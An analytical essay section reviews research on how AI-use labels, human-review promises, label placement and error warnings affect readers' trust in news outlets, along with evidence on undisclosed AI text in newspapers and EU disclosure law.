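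## Which forms of disclosure and human review keep readers' trust

An AI label tends to lower trust slightly even when the story is accurate. Newsrooms can't do much about readers' opinions of AI, but they can choose the label's length and placement, how it describes the AI's work, and whether it mentions a journalist's check. Some of these choices seem to reduce the loss of trust. But giving readers the label they ask for may not make them trust the story, and some labels preserve trust mainly because few people see them.

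### The amount of detail

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Pooja Prajod and colleagues in the Netherlands compared short and long labels disclosing AI use. They recruited 40 people around a research institute's campus, each of whom read twelve short articles in three sessions. Each session's articles appeared under the name of one fictional outlet. The first session had no labels. In the other two, some participants saw a one-line label, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The rest saw a detailed label that listed the tasks AI had done, promised that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

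After each article, participants could spend a token to see which news report it was based on. They believed their tokens were limited, but the supply was unlimited. After each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet. Trust scores ran from 3 to 15.

| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outlet | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Trust in political articles | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
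| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that detailed disclosures lowered trust and subscriptions but one-line disclosures did not, and that both led readers to check sources more. The drop in trust ratings appeared only for lifestyle articles. Ratings for political articles were about the same regardless of disclosure, and readers trusted the outlet as much with a detailed disclosure as with none.

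The fall in subscriptions is larger, but it is based on very few people. The analysis covers 34 participants, 18 of whom saw detailed labels. Four of those 18 would subscribe when the labels described articles written largely by AI, compared with nine at the 50% rate from the unlabelled session. The gap of 16 percentage points between one-line and detailed labels has a margin of error of at least 23 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

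The order of the sessions is another problem, because the unlabelled one always came first. Participants may have become harder to please as the hour went on. They may also have saved their tokens for later. Eight said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article.

The detailed label also disclosed more AI use. One version said that AI had handled "initial story development, writing, and factual synthesis". Readers put off by that label may have objected to how the newsroom had used AI rather than to the length of the explanation.

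A much larger experiment points the other way. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes research by an organisation that advises newsrooms on trust, together with Benjamin Toff, who also co-wrote the experiment on HeyWire's automated articles. They showed 3,995 Americans one of four stories from a fictional outlet. Some people saw no label and others saw a label stating that the newsroom had not used AI. The rest saw one of four AI labels:

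- AI was used
- AI was used, and how
- AI was used, how, and that a human had reviewed the result
- AI was used, how, that a human had reviewed the result, and why the newsroom used AI

People's confidence in the outlet rose as the AI label became more detailed, but it was highest among those who saw no label or a label saying that AI was not used.

This study is better evidence about detail than the Dutch one because it had over a hundred times as many participants and added information to the labels step by step. It cannot show which addition mattered most, since nobody saw the sentence about human review without the explanation of how AI was used. People also noticed longer labels more often, which should have made the loss of confidence worse, so the averages may understate how much the extra information reassured those who read it.

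The two results may also differ because the participants had different prior beliefs. Nearly everyone in the Dutch study already believed that newsrooms use AI, so a one-line label gave them little new information, while the detailed one gave them new things to worry about. Even the short label may have surprised many Americans.

In the American experiment, more detailed AI labels helped most among people who knew how journalism works. These people had the most confidence in the outlet when they saw no label and the least when they saw an AI label, but a fuller explanation reduced that loss. People who distrust news in general had little confidence in the outlet whichever AI label they saw.

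### What AI did, and the word for it

Readers react strongly to the word a newsroom chooses to describe AI's role in a story. Merle, Schneider and Krueger (2026), in *Are all uses of AI created equal?*, showed 415 Americans a news item of about 120 words on a fashion trend, attributed to either the news agency Reuters or a marketing company's blog. A label beside the headline described the item as "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", and a footnote explained the terms.

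On a seven-point scale, message credibility averaged 3.85 for the label "generated", 4.41 for "assisted" and 5.03 for "influenced". The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, several times the usual difference between an AI label and no label. Source credibility did not change significantly with the label, and it was higher for Reuters than for the blog. Readers may therefore doubt one story from a well-known agency without trusting the agency less, although a fashion item gives them little reason to reconsider their opinion of Reuters.

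The large gap partly reflects the experiment's design. Merle and colleagues excluded 85 of the original 500 participants for misremembering the label or the type of publication, so everyone left had noticed the wording. "Influenced" did better than "generated", but no group saw the item without a label, so the experiment cannot show whether "influenced" did as well as no label would have.

Merle and colleagues recommend the label "AI-influenced" for preserving credibility, but they insist that it must match what the newsroom did. Their participants could read in a footnote that the labels meant different amounts of AI involvement, so they may have been judging the practices rather than the words. If so, newsrooms would need to have journalists do more of the work to earn the higher rating honestly.

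Readers don't always take a label to mean what the newsroom intended. Public Media Innovators, a newsletter for public broadcasters, quotes a summary of interviews about AI labels by Jessica Zier and Nicholas Diakopoulos. Interviewees took "generated" and "made by" to mean that AI had written the entire article, and "assisted" or "in conjunction" to mean that it had only helped. Altay and Gilardi's participants also seem to have taken unexplained AI labels to mean that AI had written the whole article.

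Two studies of bylines found that readers also guess when they lack information. University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* reports that people who thought AI was involved found the news less credible, even if they did not fully understand what it contributed. PsyPost's *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* reports that when the byline credited an unnamed "staff writer", some readers suspected the outlet of hiding an AI. Others thought the writing was poor and blamed AI, even when the article was supposedly by a human.

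An outlet that leaves out the label therefore can't assume that readers will credit its journalists. Naming the reporter may remove some suspicion with little effort. Labeling a story as made without AI seems less useful, at least for an unfamiliar outlet, because people in the large American experiment had similarly high confidence in the outlet when they saw no label.

Readers also react differently to different AI tasks, but there isn't yet enough evidence to rank those tasks reliably. In the first Trusting News experiment, disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents lowered the outlet's perceived trustworthiness by a small but statistically significant amount. Disclosing that AI had written a first draft also lowered it, but not significantly. The difference between the two drops may be due to chance, so these results don't show that readers mind transcription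 more than drafting.

A second experiment, with 2,008 people, tested AI summaries and translations. Summaries produced a drop that was not statistically significant, and translations produced almost none. Readers may consider translation harmless. But this experiment also used real articles from USA Today and Swissinfo, showed the outlets' names, and linked to their AI policies. Either the real, named articles or the policy links could have softened the reaction.

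Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, compared tasks in a conjoint experiment with 683 people. In a conjoint experiment, participants judge descriptions made up of several features, which the researchers combine at random. One description might pair a political story with AI translation, and the next a sports story with no AI. Because every feature appears in many different combinations, researchers can estimate the effect of each one by averaging over the others:

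effect of a feature = average rating with the feature − average rating without it

If stories with AI translation averaged 4.6 and stories without it 4.8, for example, the effect of AI translation would be −0.2. The method can test many features without a separate group of people for every combination.

Every AI disclosure that Mattis and colleagues tested made news seem less trustworthy. An earlier version of the paper, *Feeling iffy about generative AI*, reports that the effects depended on readers' politics, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. The result seems to conflict with the finding on translation from USA Today and Swissinfo. In a conjoint experiment, however, AI use is one of a few facts people are given to judge, whereas someone reading a real article may hardly think about the label.

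### A promise of human review

In a 2026 conjoint experiment in Chile, Sebastián Valenzuela and three colleagues studied how AI affects the credibility of news outlets. Their experiment is among the most direct evidence on human review. According to a summary by Twipe, which supplies technology to publishers, people trust an outlet more when a human reviews all of its AI content.

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey on generative AI and news, only about a third of people across six countries thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. An outlet that promises human review would therefore be telling many readers something they had not assumed. In a 2024 Trusting News survey described by The Journalist's Resource, 92% of respondents wanted to know that a human had vetted the AI's information.

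Despite the Chilean result, using AI may still lower trust in an outlet that reviews the output. An outlet whose journalists check everything can be more trusted than one whose journalists don't, and still be less trusted than one that does not use AI. A promise of review can remove only the distrust that comes from expecting unchecked errors.

An invented example shows the limit. Suppose learning of AI use lowers a reader's trust by 2 points if she believes a journalist checked the text and by 6 if she does not. If a third of readers assume there was a check, the average loss is

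1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 6 = 4.7 points.

If a promise of review convinces half of the others, the average loss falls to 3.3 points. Even if it convinces all of them, the loss is still 2 points.

Participants in a conjoint experiment can accept the description of an imaginary outlet as fact, but a real newspaper's readers have to decide whether to believe what the paper says about itself. This may be why a promise of human review has only modest effects on real pages. The detailed labels in the Dutch study all included such a promise, and trust in the outlet was no higher than without a label. Trusting News likewise found that learning about AI use affected people more than assurances about human checks did.

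A truthful promise of human review does not guarantee an accurate story. Reviewers missed the error in the Sacramento Bee's Swalwell article, and the New York Times's rule on reviewing AI work did not prevent it from publishing the false Poilievre quotation. "Reviewed by a human editor" could describe a quick read or a comparison of every quotation with a recording. Readers care about review because they worry that AI makes things up, so a label would address their concern better if it named the checks the newsroom had made.

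### Where the label appears

In their second experiment, Toff and Trusting News put the same disclosure in different places on the page. Over 80% of people noticed it at the bottom of the article or in the sidebar, but only 44% noticed it when they had to move the cursor over an icon to see it. For the translated story, that second figure was 26%.

Trusting News suggests that a label readers have to click on may be a "happy medium", since it discloses the use of AI without attracting attention that could provoke general fears about AI. This probably does protect trust, but partly because many readers never learn that the newsroom used AI.

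Placing the label at the top, as Twipe recommends, makes it harder to miss, but people may still not read it. The Dutch labels stood above the article, and participants were told to read them first. Six of the 40 still missed or skipped the label in at least one session. Prajod and colleagues left those six out of their analysis, so the results describe more attentive readers than a news site is likely to have.

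Of the 11 participants who preferred the one-line label, eight suggested a short notice as a compromise, with more information available on request. Everyone would then see that the newsroom used AI and would need to click only for the explanation, whereas an icon alone would hide the entire disclosure. USA Today takes roughly the compromise approach in its story summaries, which show the words "AI-assisted summary" and an icon that opens the full statement.

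### What readers ask for and what raises their trust

When asked directly, 94% of respondents to the 2024 survey wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI, and 87% wanted to know the reasons for it. The survey collected more than 6,000 responses from the audiences of ten news organisations.

In a later Trusting News study, ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put such disclosures on real stories and invited readers to answer a survey. The newsrooms wrote their own labels, most of which mentioned human review. Of the readers who responded, 42% said the label made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said more likely.

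About 47% of respondents felt positive about the information in the labels, and 32% felt negative. Since 30% trusted the story more because of the labels, at least 17% of respondents appreciated the information without trusting the story more. Many respondents also asked for more detail about how and why the newsroom had used AI.

The Dutch participants showed the same split between preference and trust. Twenty-two of the 34 preferred the detailed label, even though people were least willing to subscribe after seeing it. Half of the participants said they would think well of an outlet for disclosing its use of AI, but readers who value that openness can still decide not to pay for the outlet once they learn how it works.

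The 42% comes from people's own judgments of how a label had changed their minds, not from a measured loss of trust. The survey had no comparison group who read the same stories without labels. Respondents had also chosen to take part. They were 92% white, about 80% had at least a bachelor's degree, and many probably had strong feelings about AI. The two experiments found much smaller losses of trust, or none that they could detect.

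More troubling for newsrooms, 30% of the survey's respondents thought news organisations should never use AI. The share was lower in an earlier representative survey of Americans by the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation, so the 30% figure probably overstates opposition among the public. But the respondents were readers of these outlets, and losing them would hurt the outlets more than putting off people who never visit.

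A better-worded label, even one that explains why the newsroom used AI, is unlikely to win over readers who object to any use of it. A link to a published policy might help with the more than 60% who would accept AI if newsrooms first set clear ethical guidelines, but no experiment described here tested the link separately.

Newsrooms also can't count on younger readers to be more accepting of AI. Among respondents under 35, 31% said the label made them "much less likely" to trust the story, compared with 20% of those aged 55 or over. People who used AI at least weekly were more favourable, and over 40% of them trusted the story more after seeing the label. But younger people use AI more often and were still more hostile to it in the news, so being familiar with AI does not by itself lead people to accept it there.

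### Whether labels serve readers or the newsroom

Readers may want a label to help them decide what to believe, while newsrooms may judge it by whether it preserves trust. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) argues that neither one-line nor detailed labels achieve journalists' aim of building trust through transparency. It draws on an experiment with 34 readers, apparently the same one described above, so it adds more argument than new evidence.

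The wording of the Dutch labels shows how the two purposes can conflict. One short label stated that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process". A participant doubted that their mother would know what that meant. One detailed label referred to the outlet's "commitment to transparency and responsible innovation", which may improve the outlet's image but gives readers nothing to act on. Participants found the list of AI tasks and the address for reporting errors more useful. Two worried that outlets might misrepresent how much they used AI in order to look open.

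Readers don't necessarily need a long explanation every time an outlet uses AI. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes earlier research in which people wanted transparency but often preferred a general statement of an outlet's AI policy to labels on stories where AI did routine work. Their trust came mainly from the outlet's reputation. A few of the Dutch participants likewise cared more about who was disclosing AI use than about what the disclosure said.

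The rise in source-checking is weak evidence that readers trusted the outlet less. Prajod and colleagues treated checking in the token task as a sign of lower trust, reasoning that people check what they doubt. But in interviews, 22 participants said interest in the topic had led them to check at least one source, and 19 mentioned trust. Willingness to subscribe depended much more clearly on trust.

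Extra checking benefits readers if it helps them find errors. Suppose a reader has time to check 30 of 100 articles. AI wrote 20 of the 100, with errors in 10%, and journalists wrote 80, with errors in 2%. If she picks articles at random, she will check, on average, about 1.1 of the 3.6 articles that contain an error. If labels lead her to check all 20 AI articles and ten others, she will check 2.2 of them, about twice as many for the same effort.

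There is no sign that the Dutch labels led people to check the articles where AI had done the most work. The reported averages imply that people with one-line labels checked 41% of the lightly edited articles and 42% of those written largely by AI. With detailed labels, they checked 51% and 40%. The gap with detailed labels could be due to chance in such a small group. The detailed label for light editing also mentioned "fact-check suggestions", which may have prompted more checking by making readers think about errors.

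Readers who check an article also need to be able to see whether it reported its source correctly. A token revealed only the original report's headline and its publisher's logo, which could reassure someone that a source existed but could not show whether the article had reported it correctly. Readers need the source itself, as in the list of links to original reports that Toff and Simon tested. For a quotation from a public speech, the newsroom could link to the recording, which would have let any reader of the Times's Carney article check the quotation as Iris did.

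## Whether disclosure protects an outlet when an error comes out

Labelling AI-assisted stories usually lowers trust in a newspaper slightly when no error has come out. If an AI error does come out, the label could help the paper regain some of that trust, because readers already knew about the AI and can't accuse the paper of hiding it. A paper that hadn't disclosed its use of AI would have to explain the secrecy as well as the error.

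There are four possible situations, and researchers have studied them very unevenly.

| | No error comes out | An AI error comes out |
|---|---|---|
| **AI use disclosed** | Many experiments on news, in which trust usually falls slightly | No experiment on news |
| **AI use hidden** | Readers see an ordinary story, though some suspect AI | No experiment on news |

Researchers would have to compare the two situations in the right-hand column to measure how much disclosure protects an outlet. Nobody appears to have done this for a news outlet. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which someone exposes hidden AI use but there is no error, and from one in which an insurer lets a customer down.

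Experiments on news have mostly tested labels on stories without errors. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) found that an AI label did not make their 207 participants feel more manipulated than a label crediting a journalist did. They warn that leaving the label off could make readers feel manipulated. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because none of the participants discovered unlabelled AI use.

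### Owning up or getting caught

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 people, on what happens when someone admits to using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, did not prevent the drop.

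If these percentages are drops from the average rating, they are larger than those found for news. On the same measure, the label on HeyWire's automated articles lowered trust in the outlet by about 7%, and AI authorship lowered trust in the fictional outlet in the German study by about 10%.

Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example by running the work through an AI detector. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), the researchers' own article, concludes that being upfront may be the better policy. Neither article gives the size of the extra drop.

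The advice to disclose AI use suits people who expect to be caught. Comparing those who disclose with those who are exposed leaves out people whose AI use is never discovered, and who lose no trust.

The settings also differ from news. In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann argue that admitting to AI use makes work look less typical of how the job is done. The person then seems less committed and less authentic, and trust falls. Commitment matters a great deal to a client who is paying for a designer's effort, but a newspaper reader mostly needs the story to be true and may not care how long it took to write. But newspapers sell honesty in a way that designers don't, so readers might mind concealment more than clients do.

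The exposures in these experiments involved no mistakes in the work, just as the four articles Crikey removed contained no known falsehood. When an outlet publishes an invented quotation, the quotation itself causes part of the loss of trust, and a label cannot prevent that part.

### An insurer that denied using AI

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, came closer to testing what happens after something goes wrong. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying cover from a fictional health insurer that claimed either that it used AI or that it did not. In the scenario, they fell ill months later and the insurer paid less than expected. Participants then learned whether AI had calculated the cover, and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

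| What the insurer said | What it did | Attitude to the insurer | Likelihood of renewing | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We use AI" | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| "We don't use AI" | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| "We use AI" | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| "We don't use AI" | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla emphasise that people liked the insurer that falsely denied using AI much less than the one that truthfully denied it. The gap was 1.27 points, almost a full standard deviation. But the first insurer had also used AI to decide how much to pay a sick customer, so the two differed in more than honesty.

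Of the two insurers that used AI, the one that was honest about it scored 0.37 points higher, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla did not test this difference, and the margin of error implied by their averages is nearly as large. People were about equally unlikely to renew with either insurer. Honesty seems to have helped a little, but far less than not using AI at all.

A newspaper that hides its use of AI usually says nothing about it, which probably provokes less anger than a denial when the truth comes out. An outlet that advertises itself as free of AI takes a bigger risk, and readers may not believe it anyway. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) argues that people who think AI use is common may treat a claim of not using it as a lie told to avoid stigma. The large Trusting News experiment showed no sign of this, since a "no AI" label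 left confidence in the outlet about the same.

### When a label pays for itself

An outlet that cares only about trust has to weigh a small, regular cost against a larger one that may never arrive. Disclosure pays when

chance of discovery × extra loss if the AI use was hidden > cost of the label.

The extra loss is how much more trust a secretive outlet would lose than an open one over the same event. It leaves out the damage an error would do to both.

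Suppose, using invented numbers, that labeling AI use lowers trust in an outlet by 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, and that discovery lowers it by 20 points more if the outlet hid its use of AI than if it disclosed it. Disclosure then leads to higher trust on average if the chance of discovery is above 5%.

That chance depends on how much AI the outlet uses. If each unlabelled AI article has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed in a given year, the results are as follows.

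| Unlabelled AI articles | Chance that someone exposes at least one | Expected extra loss from hiding | Cost of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 500 | 5% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 7.9 | 1 |

An outlet that occasionally uses a chatbot to tidy a paragraph does better by not disclosing it, while one that produces thousands of AI articles should label them. The example treats each exposure as independent, but in practice one discovery leads people to search the rest of the archive, as happened with the invented freelancer Margaux Blanchard, so the loss could be larger.

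The example also assumes that every reader notices the label and hears of the discovery. If only half notice the label, it lowers trust by an average of 0.5 points. If only a tenth hear of the discovery, the average extra loss falls from 20 points to 2. With both changes, disclosure leaves the outlet better off only when the chance of discovery is above 25%.

The real measurements are discouraging for advocates of disclosure. The label on HeyWire's articles lowered trust in the outlet by 0.17 standard deviations, and denying AI use lowered trust in the insurer by about 0.3. Taken at face value, these figures mean that disclosure is better for trust only if discovery is more likely than not. I wouldn't put much weight on that result, because the figures come from a fully automated news site and a health insurer, and either could be far off for a real newspaper. But it does show that concealing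 AI use can preserve more trust on average, even if getting caught does more damage than disclosing.

If labels lead readers to check sources more often, as the small Dutch study suggested, an outlet that uses them will also have more of its errors found. Finding those errors helps readers but hurts the outlet's trust ratings, much as retractions do.

### How much hidden AI there is to discover

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing.

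The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it. If the same share of all flagged articles lacked a disclosure, the collection contained more than 16,000 articles with undisclosed AI text.

Two of the paper's authors also wrote Pangram's technical report, so they have a stake in Pangram's reputation, but their check of the program is reassuring. It flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly any could have come from a chatbot. At that rate, false alarms would make up only about 1% of the flagged news articles. The labels from a rival detector, GPTZero, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels in a test sample but only 78% of its "AI" labels. Much of the disagreement was probably over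 mixed articles, in which AI may have only polished a reporter's sentences.

Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles rated as AI-generated and 100 rated as human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones, including fabricated quotations and wrong dates. AI may not explain the whole gap, because small local papers use it most and may also have fewer editors. With a sample of 100, the true share for AI articles could be about 32% to 51%. That range implies 3,000 to 5,000 articles with an error in three months among the nearly 9,800 AI-generated articles in the collection.

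Publicised cases must be a tiny fraction of that number, so a small paper that hides its use of AI has had little reason to fear discovery so far. The rate of detected AI use was 9.3% at papers with a circulation under 100,000, where outsiders are least likely to look, and 1.7% at larger ones.

At the biggest papers, much of the undisclosed AI use is in opinion pieces. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, and 0.7% of their other articles. Guest writers, including politicians and company executives, were far more likely than staff columnists to use AI. Editors may not know that a guest writer used AI, in which case they can't disclose it, but readers may still blame the paper if someone else finds out. Russell and colleagues suggest asking contributors to declare any AI use when they submit an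 article.

Hidden AI use is also becoming easier to find. The researchers have put their results on a public website and plan to update it. Anyone with a detector can search a newspaper's archive years after publication, so an editor who stays quiet today also risks being exposed by future detectors.

### Suspicion without discovery

Readers may suspect that an outlet used AI even when it doesn't say so. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. The article had either its original photograph or a nearly identical AI-generated picture, with or without a caption stating the image's origin. Participants could then ask for the site's newsletter, and between 36% and 39% did so in each of the four groups.

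When asked whether AI had made the picture, 47% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said yes. Among those who saw the AI picture with a caption identifying it as AI-made, only 52% said yes. When the real photograph carried a photographer's credit, 43% wrongly said yes, but the drop from 47% could be due to chance.

People who believed the picture came from AI were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, whether or not they were right. They also thought less of the outlet. Adena and colleagues conclude that AI images help an outlet when nobody notices them and hurt it when people do.

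The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow. To measure the effect of unnoticed AI, they compared people who thought the AI picture was real with people who thought the real picture was AI. These groups also differed in what they believed, so the comparison only shows again that people who suspected AI wanted the newsletter less. Among people with the same belief, the picture they had seen made no systematic difference. People who already disliked the site may also have been quicker to suspect it of using AI.

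Adena and colleagues get around this problem by using only the increase in suspicion that the randomly assigned caption caused. This estimate also shows lower ratings for the outlet, though the result for newsletter requests is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. A label can also make readers suspicious of more than the item it describes. One participant wrote of the caption, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

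An outlet that uses no AI therefore still loses some of the trust it would lose by using it. This slightly weakens the case for keeping AI use secret, because some readers' trust has already fallen before anyone discovers that use.

### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Chatbots commonly carry a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and a newspaper could put a similar one under its AI summaries. Jones-Jang and Park found that people with high expectations judged an AI's failure more harshly than a human's, so a warning that lowered readers' expectations might, in theory, soften their reaction to an error.

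To protect an outlet, disclosure would first have to change readers' expectations, and general warnings seem bad at this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle false answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. One of the trials, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), tested the warning quoted in its title on medical students diagnosing with ChatGPT. Students who saw the warning followed ChatGPT's advice as much as those who didn't.

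More specific warnings change opinions but not necessarily behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A plain notice that it was an AI had no measurable effect. Banners that described this tendency lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, teaching people to doubt AI as a source made them trust it less in general but did not protect them from particular false claims.

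Some readers may find a warning reassuring. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts with disclaimers in different positions. One said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. The study is too small to show how common this reaction is, but it illustrates why researchers shouldn't rely only on asking people whether a warning affected them. Participants who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.40 from those who saw the most effective one.

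Warnings work better when they identify where errors are likely. According to Blanchard and colleagues, descriptions of the kinds of task an AI system tends to get wrong helped people catch its errors in three settings. Links to sources also made people less likely to accept wrong answers. For news, a useful warning might appear only when the chatbot has failed to find a relevant article. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answered 51% to 61% of questions about the day's news correctly with web search off, compared with 89% to 97% with it on. Readers can't tell which case applies from a warning that looks the same in both.

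None of these studies measured whether a warning shifts blame to the reader. Courts have so far tended to hold organisations and professionals responsible for what their AI tools produce. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, so the case is weak evidence about warnings. Judges have also punished lawyers who filed documents containing invented cases, and treated the fault as a failure to check.

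I expect readers to take a similar view of newspapers. Chatbot users can be told to check the answers, but people read a newspaper so that they don't have to check. A warning under an article that it may contain AI errors might persuade them that nobody had checked it. An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same AI error and warning only half of them beforehand.

### What the law requires

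Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that they used AI. The Act set 2 August 2026 for the rule to take effect.

The rule has a large exception for text that has gone through human review or editorial control and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper that edits its AI drafts can therefore leave out the label, but a site that publishes automated articles with no human check cannot. As worded, the exception applies even if the review missed errors, so readers in Europe may learn that an article involved AI only when a missed error comes out.

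Other parts of the law could make undisclosed AI use easier to discover. *Unspectacular Feed* explains that the Act requires AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output, with exceptions for some standard edits. If the marks survive when a journalist copies text into an article, a reader's software might be able to find them.

American labelling rules do less for newspaper readers. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers to embed hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible label. It does not require newspapers to label AI-written articles. A federal bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, proposed clear and lasting disclosures on AI-generated content.

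Outlets would still lose trust by labelling AI use if the law required it, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when disclosure was compulsory. A legal duty would change the break-even calculation, though, by adding a legal penalty to the other consequences of being caught. Newsrooms can also make disclosure compulsory for their own staff. In their University of Arizona article, Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can make people follow such a policy if the organisation enforces it strictly with tools such as AI detectors. But even a detector as accurate as Pangram appears to be would wrongly flag about 170 human-written articles in a collection the size of Russell and colleagues'.
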